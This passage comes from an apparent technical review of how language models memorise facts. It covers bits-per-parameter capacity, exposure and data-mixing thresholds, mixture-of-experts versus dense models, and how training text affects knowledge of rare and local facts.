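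The number of real facts a model can store also grows linearly with its size. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, using a table of 10 million companies with details such as founding dates, legal representatives and longitudes. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still reproducing at least 95% of them. A line fitted to their small models also predicted the capacity of a model about eight times larger.

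The researchers repeated the test on Wikidata, which has about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise them all in 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact, many more than a founding year would need if each parameter stored 2 bits. Names and other long values take more bits than a year, and 100 passes are too few for a model to reach its full capacity.

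Models also waste some of their capacity. Lu and colleagues trained a model to name a company's representative and to name the company from the representative. The model seemed to store these as two separate facts, since it did no better than when the reversed facts concerned different companies.

### A challenge to the straight line

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated transformers' capacity because they trained the models too briefly and tuned them too little. They generated random facts, each with a subject, relation and object, and searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn every fact in a set, allowing up to 40,000 exposures. The width the model needed (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.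 Learning 49,920 facts took 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which holds one such list for every token in the vocabulary.

Most of the capacity comes from the embedding table. Each invented entity had its own token, so adding entities also added parameters. In the largest test, the table had 16,643 rows of about 19 numbers each. These roughly 316,000 parameters made up 99% of the total. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found a capacity of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in the six largest tests, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

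In another experiment, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 and cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. By their formula for model size, this is about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary, with no separate token for each small county, so the parameters not tied to individual tokens have to hold most local facts. It therefore remains a reasonable working rule that capacity is proportional to total parameters, at least for models trained long enough.

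| Researchers or paper | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.2 |

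All of these figures are for dense models. Allen-Zhu and Li found only slightly lower capacity per total parameter in MoE models.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Few local facts appear 1,000 times in a model's training text, so how much a model can store after fewer exposures matters more here than its maximum capacity. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted invented facts into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

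Other experiments found that models learn very little from only a few exposures to a fact. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), an early test of the language model BERT, reported accuracy of about 80% for facts seen 100 times and close to zero for those seen fewer than 15 times. Lu and colleagues found that their models could memorise hardly any facts accurately in fewer than about 35 passes over the training data.

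However, there is no fixed minimum number of exposures for learning a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models learned and forgot during pretraining. The models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times in the text and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. A fact counted as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so lucky guesses may account for some of the rare facts counted as learned.

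The timing of exposures also matters, because training on later text can erase what a model has learned. One of Lu and colleagues' models gave the correct author for 76.1% of the books in its training data. After further training on company longitudes alone, it gave the correct author for none. Ordinary pretraining mixes subjects, so the loss should be much smaller, but a fact that appears only early in training is still at risk.

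### Thresholds in mixed text

Most experiments on capacity use text that contains only the facts to be learned. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) instead mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web pages. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb when they made up more than about 30%.

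More training did not help below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers trained the model 16 times longer, until it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Lack of storage capacity cannot explain this. If each biography holds about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's similar data, all 320,000 hold about 15 million bits, while a model with 70 million parameters should be able to store about 140 million.

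Gu and colleagues also found a threshold in model size. They trained models of different sizes while keeping the share of biographies in the training data fixed. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%. This threshold was higher when biographies made up a smaller share of the data.

Their explanation is that facts compete with everything else in the text for a limited number of bits. Training lowers the model's average prediction error, or loss. If a fact comes up in a share *f* of predictions, storing one bit of it lowers the loss by *f*. The model could instead use that bit to predict web text slightly better. If the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as

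*L*(*M*) = *C* + *A* *M*^(−α),

then one more bit lowers it by α*A* *M*^(−α−1). Ignoring the small share of text taken up by the facts, storing the fact reduces the loss more only when

*f* > α*A* *M*^(−α−1).

A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from learning another pattern, and the threshold frequency at which it learns a fact drops. From their models' losses on web text, Gu and colleagues predicted that this threshold would be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.28. They measured an exponent of 1.15, which means that a model ten times larger learns facts about 14 times rarer.

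The theory also predicts that removing some of the biographies could increase the number a model learns, because the rest then appear more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with 1.28 million biographies and a model with 410 million parameters. The model learned almost nothing from the full set. When they kept just over half of the biographies, it correctly recalled about 40% of the facts in the full set.

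Allen-Zhu and Li found similar competition between useful and useless facts. They filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. The model's capacity for the useful biographies, which each appeared 100 times, fell to a twentieth of what it was without the filler. The loss disappeared when the filler instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people. The loss therefore depends more on how much new information the filler contains than on how long it is.

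There is some evidence for such thresholds in full-size models. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions about Wikidata facts and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. In all three families, larger models reached the target accuracy on less common facts, although the rate differed between families. A real test mixes facts with many thresholds, so its score would rise gradually even if the model learned each fact suddenly.

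### Where the frequency cutoff falls

A simple model shows why size can help a lot on one test and not at all on another. Suppose that a language model has *N* parameters that store *b* bits each, and that every fact takes *h* bits. Training stores the most common fact first, then the second most common, and so on until the room runs out. The rarest fact that fits then has the rank

*K* = *bN*/*h*.

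A model with ten times as many parameters can store ten times as many facts. At 2 bits per parameter and 10 bits per fact, a model with 8 billion parameters can store the 1.6 billion most common facts, and one with 80 billion can store the 16 billion most common.

The gain in accuracy depends on where the test questions fall in this ranking. If they are spread evenly over the logarithm of the rank, from *r*₁ to *r*₂, there are as many questions on facts ranked between 1 and 10 million as on those between 10 and 100 million. Accuracy is then

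log₁₀(*K*/*r*₁) / log₁₀(*r*₂/*r*₁),

as long as *K* lies between *r*₁ and *r*₂. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 1/log₁₀(*r*₂/*r*₁), which is the same amount at every size. If the test runs from rank 1 million to rank 1 trillion, a span of six factors of ten, the gain is 16.7 points each time.

| Facts in the test | 8 billion parameters | 80 billion parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 million to 1 trillion, spread evenly over the logarithm | 53% | 70% | 17 points |
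| All within the first billion | 100% | 100% | None |
| All between ranks 2 billion and 15 billion | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| All beyond rank 16 billion | 0% | 0% | None |

Li also explains the steady rise in his test by a frequency cutoff, but he attributes the rise's logarithmic shape to the number of facts above that cutoff. If frequencies follow a power law, as he assumes, that number grows as a power of the cutoff, much faster than a logarithm. The rise is logarithmic because Li gave each level of obscurity the same number of questions. His 15.9 points per tenfold increase would correspond to a test that spans about 6.3 factors of ten in rarity.

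In this simple model, LocalBench's flat narrative scores would mean that all the Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters can answer about 28% of the questions, and that even the largest can answer almost none of the rest. If the questions were spread evenly over six factors of ten, going from 14 to 235 billion parameters would have added about 20 points. County questions could well fall into two such groups, with some answers on many web pages and others in a single news article. But the scores would look the same if something other than storage were limiting the models.

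### Departures from the simple model

Several of the simple model's assumptions don't hold in real training. One is that a language model uses all its capacity for facts, when it also has to learn grammar, reasoning and everything else in the text. Gu and colleagues' threshold allows for this, and the result changes surprisingly little. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frequency of a scholarly topic is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power of 1.23. If other facts follow the same rule, a language model that reaches facts 14 times rarer stores about 8.6 times as many, which is close to the simple model's ten.

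Another assumption is that facts do not interfere with one another. Smith and colleagues propose that models store facts in overlapping form, so each fact adds noise to the recall of others. Adding parameters reduces this noise, but slowly. Under their simplest assumptions, the number of facts a model can store grows only as its size to the power of 0.41, so a model ten times larger stores about 2.6 times as many. Accuracy on a test spread evenly over the logarithm would still rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in size, but by about 7 points instead of 17.

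To test their account, Smith and colleagues asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality across 16 dense models. The researchers acknowledge that this result is consistent with their account but does not prove it. The result also confirms that model size and topic frequency can partly substitute for each other.

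The simple model also treats each fact as either stored or missing, but a language model may retain only part of the information. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved that this causes errors even when the training text includes every fact. Suppose that a model's confidence scores carry *R* bits of information per fact, and that true statements are only a tiny share of the plausible ones. If the model accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least a share 2^(−*R*) of the false ones, or at least a quarter with 2 bits per fact. A model with too little information about a county will therefore either reject some true statements about it or accept many false ones.

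Finally, the simple model assumes that each fact appears often enough in training for the language model to learn it. Training a larger model on the same text doesn't give it more exposures to a rare fact, so it can only do better by learning more from each exposure.

### Room for county statistics

One value for each of LocalBench's 34 indicators in all of the roughly 3,100 American counties makes 105,400 facts. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values, which is generous for a test that accepts answers within 2%. Even for a quantity that ranges from one to a million, about 350 well-spaced answers would cover every case, and choosing among them takes less than 9 bits. The total is

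3,100 × 34 × 10 ≈ 1.1 million bits.

At 2 bits per parameter, about half a million parameters could hold them all. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the parameters in Qwen3-8B, and that model answered only 3.1% of LocalBench's numerical questions correctly. Lu and colleagues' estimate for Wikidata implies 67 parameters per fact. At that rate, the table would need about 7 million parameters, which is still less than a thousandth of the model.

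Large models therefore have enough room for county statistics alone, so a lack of space for those facts does not explain why models miss them. They also have room for any other small collection, such as the opening years of all the bridges in France, but not for all such collections together. Lu and colleagues estimate that Wikidata alone would fill a model with a trillion parameters. Capacity matters because facts compete for it, and it determines how common a fact must be before a model learns it.

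Too few exposures and competition from other text are more likely causes of the low scores. Gu and colleagues found that a model with 70 million parameters began to learn biographies once each made up about one millionth of the training text. If this threshold keeps falling with model size at the rate they measured, then in a training text of 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3's, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1,400 exposures to a fact and one with 235 billion would need about 30. This is a very long extrapolation from small models and invented biographies, and the rare facts learned in *LMEnt* suggest that the true numbers may be lower. But a county statistic with only a handful of exposures would be below both thresholds.

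If this is right, a developer could teach even a fairly small model these statistics by repeating them. Showing it each of the 105,400 facts 1,400 times in 30-token sentences would take about 4.4 billion tokens, or roughly 0.01% of Qwen3's training text. The developer would have to add the repetition, because increasing a model's size does not increase how often a table appears on the web.

No model, whatever its size, can store a fact that is missing from its training text. Some of LocalBench's calculated indicators may be missing in this way, and a model that has not stored the figures behind those indicators can only estimate them. Estimates are sometimes good enough. Lu and colleagues found that a model could give the longitude of a company it had never seen if the company's name included its region and the model had learned the longitudes of other companies in that region.

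## Controlled comparisons of mixture-of-experts and dense models

When researchers train both designs on the same text, an MoE model learns many more facts than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and nearly as many as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Extra experts help much less with reasoning. Routing could make an MoE model miss rare facts, but no experiment has shown that it does.

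These experiments help to estimate how large a dense model would have to be to know as much as Qwen3-235B-A22B. The answer is 22 billion parameters if knowledge depends on active parameters, or 235 billion if it depends on total parameters. A common rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the two, √(22 × 235), which is about 72 billion.

### Two proofs about experts

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) begins with two proofs about one-layer transformers. One concerns a reasoning problem in which the input lists the links in a network of points. The model must decide whether a path of exactly two links leads from a given start to a given end, which requires some point with links to both.

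Attention has to gather the relevant links into one list of numbers whose length equals the model's width. If the list is too short, networks with different answers can produce the same list. The router and experts work only from this list, so the model cannot distinguish those networks however many experts it has. The necessary width grows almost in proportion to the number of points in the network, and a dense model whose width equals that number can solve the problem.

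The number of parameters in a dense layer grows with the square of its width, so an MoE layer with *K* experts and the same total number of parameters must be narrower by a factor of √*K*. With 64 experts, it is one eighth as wide. Beyond a certain number of experts, the MoE model is too narrow to solve a problem that the dense model can solve. The proof covers only a single layer, though, and practical models have dozens.

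The other proof concerns pure memorisation. A model must attach the right one of two labels to each of *n* random sequences, and the labels follow no pattern. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the sequences. A model with *W* parameters of *c* bits each can represent at most 2^(*cW*) different functions, so it needs at least *n*/*c* parameters. A dense model has to use all of them on every token. An MoE model can divide the sequences among its experts, so that each memorises only about *n*/*K* of them. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its active parameters then number

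*n*/*K* + *Km*,

where *m* is the width and *Km* is the size of the router. The best choice of *K* is √(*n*/*m*). For 100 million sequences and a width of 1,000, that means about 316 experts and some 600,000 active parameters, where a dense model would need around 100 million. The total is roughly the same in both designs.

Most local facts resemble the memorisation problem, because a model can't work out that the town of Eliot was founded in 1810 from other facts about the town. But the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them.

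### Phone books and pretraining runs

Jelassi and colleagues tested how much models could memorize by training them on generated phone books with up to 3 million entries, each pairing a five-letter name with an eight-digit number. They measured the largest phone book from which each model could recall at least 90% of the numbers exactly. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models with 8 to 64 experts, two of them active per token, matched dense models with the same total number of parameters. An MoE model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

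The models trained on each phone book at most 15 times, so MoE models can learn facts from few repetitions. This was easier than ordinary training, however, because every repetition had the same wording and the models had no other text to learn.

On a reasoning task, finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, more experts helped little. Accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

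The researchers then trained all the models, dense and MoE, on the same amount of text, about 65 billion tokens of educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia. A dense model therefore used more computation than an MoE model of the same total size. On five tests of world knowledge, including the trivia questions of TriviaQA, dense and MoE models of the same total size scored about the same. On tests of commonsense and mathematics, MoE models scored lower than dense models of the same total size. Adding experts brought limited gains on these tests, and making the model wider worked better.

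Jelassi and colleagues also compared models that predicted unseen text equally well. The MoE models scored higher on world knowledge and about the same on reasoning, so the MoE design seems to favour memorising. These knowledge tests are limited evidence on local facts because they ask mostly about things that Wikipedia covers, and the training text included practice questions from the same tests.

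### Capacity in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented biographies to measure directly how much knowledge MoE models store. They replaced each feed-forward block of a small model with 32 narrower experts. If d is the model's width, each layer then had 64d² parameters in the experts and 4d² in attention. Each token used only 2d² of the expert parameters but all of the attention parameters, for a total of 6d² out of 68d², or 8.8%.

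The MoE model's capacity per total parameter was lower than a dense model's by a factor of 1.3 when each fact had 1,000 exposures and by 1.5 when each had 100. If capacity depended on active parameters, it should have been lower by a factor of about 11. These results imply that the MoE model stored about 8 times as many facts as a dense model with the same active parameters. The result held even when the router sent each token to only one expert.

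Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that storage is not the reason when an MoE model does worse than a dense model of the same total size. The somewhat larger loss at 100 exposures may mean that MoE models are at a greater disadvantage on rare facts, but they did not test fewer than 100 exposures. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which tests whether heavily compressed models can still define rare words, cites the result to suggest that storage capacity protected its two MoE models. It presents this as an inference because Allen-Zhu and Li never compressed an MoE model.

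### More experts, same active parameters

Later studies confirm that adding experts improves knowledge, and some find that it can eventually harm reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Among models with the same number of active parameters, accuracy on TriviaQA rose steadily with the number of experts. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to a peak and could then fall.

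Models reasoned best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. Their trivia scores kept improving when the researchers added parameters beyond that point without adding text. Neither further training with reinforcement learning nor more computation when answering removed this difference between reasoning and trivia.

The division between memory and reasoning is less clear than these results suggest. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, as memorisation, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as commonsense reasoning. TriviaQA is a better guide to knowledge of local facts because a model cannot work out most of the answers by reasoning.

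*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of runs, covering over 2,000 models with 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. At equal active parameters, more total parameters almost always lowered the loss on unseen text, even when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as each token used. Splitting a dense block into smaller parts without adding parameters made the results worse, so the benefit came from the added parameters rather than the division into experts.

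The smallest models were exceptions. MoE models with 10 million active parameters beat dense ones only when the researchers gave them 20 times as much text, and those with 20 million needed 5 times as much. Extra experts evidently need enough training text to be useful.

### Equal total parameters

Comparisons at equal total size are less favorable to MoE models, because the dense model does more computation per token. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained three very small models on the same children's stories and repeated each run three times.

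| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | 1.655 |
| MoE | 21.1 million | 14.8 million | 1.579 |
| Large dense | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 1.561 |

The MoE model achieved about 81% of the larger dense model's improvement, and the remaining gap was still shrinking when training ended. The stories contain few facts about the world, so this comparison measures prediction in general.

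An MoE model can also outperform a dense model of the same total size when both are trained with the same amount of computation. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. The best MoE models used about 20% of their parameters per token. Because each token took less computation, a 2-billion-parameter MoE model could be trained on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model for the same computation, and it predicted unseen text slightly better.

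The extra text itself helps the MoE model learn rare facts, because each fact is likely to appear more often in training. The researchers separated this effect from that of the MoE design by training other MoE models repeatedly on only as much text as the dense model was trained on. The table shows scores on four tests of academic knowledge for models with 7 billion parameters. The dense model in the table used nearly twice as much computation as the MoE models.

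| Test | Dense | MoE, new text | MoE, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.3% | 32.9% | 24.6% |
| MMLU-Redux | 28.9% | 30.9% | 23.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.1% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 31.2% | 31.6% | 32.1% |

When trained on new text, the MoE model roughly matched the dense one. When trained on repeated text, its MMLU score fell to chance level for four-option questions, but its CMMLU score did not fall. All the scores are low, so small differences mean little. Still, Li, Xuyang and colleagues report that repetition generally lowered knowledge scores considerably and hardly affected reasoning. Much of an MoE model's knowledge gain at equal computation may therefore come from training on more varied text.

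*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares MoE and dense models at equal active parameters and likewise finds that MoE models overfit more to repeated data. A model that overfits learns the particular sentences it has seen but predicts new ones less well. This could be a problem for developers who try to teach an MoE model rare local facts by repeating a few documents.

### Models with memory tables

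If an MoE model's inactive parameters mainly store information, a simple lookup table might do some of the same work with less computation. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested this idea with a component called Engram. It converts the last few tokens into positions in a large table and retrieves the numbers stored there. A gate then compares these numbers with the context and reduces their influence if they do not fit. For example, when a text mentions Lawrence Heritage State Park, the table can supply information about the name that a normal transformer has to assemble over several layers.

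The researchers kept total parameters, active parameters and computation the same, and moved some of the inactive parameters from the experts to the table. The loss was lowest with 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters in the table. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.725 with experts alone to 1.711. Moving more than that made the model worse, because a table cannot replace computation.

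In a model with 27 billion parameters, the table raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points, the CMMLU score by 4.0, and the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by 5.0. The larger gain in reasoning suggests that the table did more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues found that it relieved the early layers of reconstructing fixed phrases, which left more of the network for other work. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts store facts poorly.

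They also attached tables of increasing size, up to about 13 billion parameters, to an MoE model with 3 billion parameters. As the tables grew, the loss kept falling at a predictable rate, with no increase in computation per token. This is further evidence that stored parameters are useful even when a model reads only a few of them at a time.

A table that selects entries only by wording retrieves the same entry for two places with the same name, such as Putnam in Connecticut and Putnam in Florida, if the preceding words match. Engram's gate can suppress an unsuitable entry but cannot fetch a better one. *MoME* (2026) proposes a table whose lookup also depends on the wider context.

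### How routing could lose a rare fact

The router may spread the few mentions of a fact over too many experts. Suppose a founding year appears 32 times in the training text of a Qwen3 MoE model, which uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer. If the router chose at random, each expert would process only two mentions on average, and any two mentions would share an average of half an expert per layer (8 × 8/128 = 0.5). In a dense model, each layer's feed-forward block processes all 32 mentions.

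However, routers do not choose experts at random. If all 32 mentions go to the same eight experts, those experts are trained on the fact as often as a dense block would be. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that routing is fairly consistent. Their model had 32 experts, with one active per token, and was trained on each fact 100 times. Random routing would have given each expert about three exposures to a fact, yet the model stored two-thirds as much per parameter as a dense one. The attention layers could not have stored all of this, because they had only 6% of the parameters.

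The other possible problem arises when someone asks about the fact. A model may have learned Eliot's founding year from a sentence about the incorporation of towns in York County. A direct question is worded differently, so the router may select other experts and leave the ones that store the year inactive. A dense model can also fail to recall the fact, but not in this way, because it uses all its parameters for every answer.

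Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They studied neurons, the small units that make up an expert, in six MoE models including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two samples of text from the same field, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of their most important neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different fields. Most experts contained neurons for several fields.

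The form of a task also affected which neurons were important. Within one subject, multiple-choice questions and tasks with written answers shared only about 35% of their important neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples of the same form. But Zhou and colleagues studied whole fields rather than single facts, and they did not test whether changing the form stopped models from giving answers they could otherwise give.

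### Tracing facts to experts

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. A model often answers a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. The researchers asked Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion total parameters) hundreds of factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. One question was which species scientists first associate with stone tools (*Homo habilis*).

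For each question, they looked for experts that had more weight in the languages where the model was right than in those where it was wrong. They left out the first and last layers, which mostly handle the language itself, and any expert that was important for many questions. This left at most 25 of about 6,000 experts per question. They then switched those experts off and asked the question again. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong.

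| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Identified for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Some facts clearly depend on a small number of experts, but more than half of the correct answers stayed correct when experts were switched off, and a few wrong answers became right. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that models can often retrieve a fact in more than one way. Switching experts off had much less effect on questions that a model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Models may have fewer ways to retrieve rare facts, which would make those facts more vulnerable to a poor choice of experts.

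To test whether poor routing caused the wrong answers, the researchers raised the router's scores for the identified experts in every language so that more questions would reach them, but the answers did not improve. They suggest that these experts cannot retrieve a fact unless earlier layers have supplied the right information. The unusual routing may then be a symptom of an earlier failure, such as the model not recognising the name in that language.

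The attempt was brief and simple, so it does not rule out routing failure. A better test would record which experts a model uses on the sentence that taught it a fact, then make it use the same experts on the question. The test would also need a dense model for comparison, because dense models answer inconsistently across languages too. Researchers have shown that routing differs between right and wrong answers, but they have only proposed that routing failure causes missing facts.

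### Testing the three size rules

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for counting active parameters. It derives an upper limit on an MoE model's error that depends on the model's active parameters, plus a term for routing. The derivation assumes that the model is learning a smooth function, in which similar inputs have similar outputs. Founding years don't fit this assumption, since a town's year may be very different from its neighbour's. The paper also describes its result as a conservative baseline that experts might improve on by specialising.

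Loss on ordinary text depends on both sizes. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted a formula to 446 training runs at the Chinese company Tencent. With the number and type of active experts fixed, it is

*L* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *c*/*N*ₐ^α + *hN*ₐ/*N* + ε,

where *N* is the total number of parameters, *N*ₐ the active number and *D* the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. The terms in *N* and *N*ₐ both shrink as those numbers grow, so neither size alone determines the loss. The term *hN*ₐ/*N* is a penalty for using too large a share of the parameters at once, which in these runs meant having fewer and larger experts.

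The geometric mean of an MoE model's total and active parameter counts is a tolerable estimate of the size of a dense model with similar general performance. Li, Xuyang and colleagues cite an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters that performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, close to the geometric mean of 6.3 billion. For Wael's MoE model, the geometric mean is 17.6 million, which is a little low. Interpolating between the two dense models suggests that a dense model would need about 19.7 million parameters to reach the same loss.

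The geometric mean greatly underestimates how many facts an MoE model can store. It implies that Allen-Zhu and Li's MoE model would have 3.4 times less capacity than a dense model with the same total parameters, but the measured reduction was only 1.3 to 1.5 times. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses a similar share of its parameters per token to their model. If the same reduction applies, it can store as many facts as a dense model with about 157 to 181 billion parameters. This is a long extrapolation from small models trained on facts about invented people, but it is the only one of these estimates based on measurements of stored facts.

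Published scores for the Qwen3 family allow a rough check. A straight line fitted to the scores of the dense models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts a score for any equivalent size. The table compares these predictions with the actual scores on INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge, and on Li's test of rare facts.

| Test and model | Active parameters | Geometric mean | Total parameters | Actual score |
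|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54% | 61% | 68% | 67.0% |
| INCLUDE, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66% | 73% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Li's test, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39% | 43% | 46% | 44.8% |
| Li's test, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45% | 49% | 53% | 54.7% |

The prediction from active parameters is the furthest off in every row. The prediction from total parameters is the closest in three of the four rows, and the geometric mean is closest for the larger model's INCLUDE score. The total-parameter prediction for that score, 80%, is probably too high, because it extends the line to seven times the size of the largest dense model, and gains among the dense models were already slowing. The larger model's score on Li's test is not a fair check either, because that model was used to help sort the questions. The two rows for Qwen3-30B-A3B avoid the long extrapolation, and the total-parameter prediction is closest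 in both. Li's wider comparison of 41 MoE models also supports using total parameters.

On LocalBench, Qwen3-235B-A22B ties with much smaller dense models on narrative questions. Its small number of active parameters is probably not the cause, because Qwen3-30B-A3B beats Qwen3-8B, which contradicts the active-parameter rule.

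## How the training text affects rare and regional facts

Training a model on more text about a region can raise its score on local questions more than making it several times larger. On questions about the Basque Country, a 13-billion-parameter model trained further on Basque text beat a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family without that extra training. Size still mattered, because the largest models gained the most from the extra text.

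### Counting the documents behind an answer

The experiments on storage mostly used invented facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, instead estimated how often the answers to real trivia questions appear in training text. They ran name-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the collections used to train two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, they treated documents that mention both Dante and Florence as relevant and counted them.

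The count of relevant documents includes many that don't answer the question. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. A count of 100 therefore means roughly 33 documents that give the answer.

The count is useful only if it covers documents that contain both names. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one name was unrelated to accuracy. This agrees with Li's finding that a town can be prominent even when few pages state its founding year.

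Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

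People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every relevant document from a large web collection, which removed about 30% of it. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with one trained on the whole collection.

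The new model did much worse on questions for which many documents had been removed, which is good evidence that the original model's correct answers came from those documents. On questions for which only a few had been removed, the two models scored about the same, because the original model had answered hardly any of them correctly. The experiment therefore establishes that the documents matter for common facts but is little help with rare ones, which probably include most facts about counties. A better experiment for rare facts is to add text about them and measure whether accuracy rises.

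### The forecast of a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against the logarithm of their size, and a straight line fitted very well (R² = 0.98). Extending the line implied that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match people, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives a figure of one quadrillion instead, which is a thousand times smaller.

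Later models answer many obscure questions with far fewer parameters than forecast. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, correctly answered 84% of the level 5 questions in Li's test with reasoning. In *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same model correctly answered 50.4% of 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages without search. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Neither test counts relevant documents, so they don't check the forecast directly, but together they make it look much too pessimistic.

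One likely reason is that a straight line predicts poorly when accuracy starts flat and then climbs steeply. On level 5 of Li's test, for example, Llama models scored 0% with 1 billion parameters, 3% with 8 billion and 22% with 70 billion. Llama 4 Maverick scored 51% with 402 billion, but a line through the first two points would not reach that score until about 10²⁴ parameters, and a line through the second and third would not reach it until about 1.9 trillion. The BLOOM line covered larger models and fitted well, so its error is probably less extreme, but it carries the same risk.

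Another reason is that training texts have grown. The largest models of 2022 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion. If the number of documents about a fact grew a hundredfold, the pattern in the BLOOM results suggests a gain of about 20 points with no change in model size.

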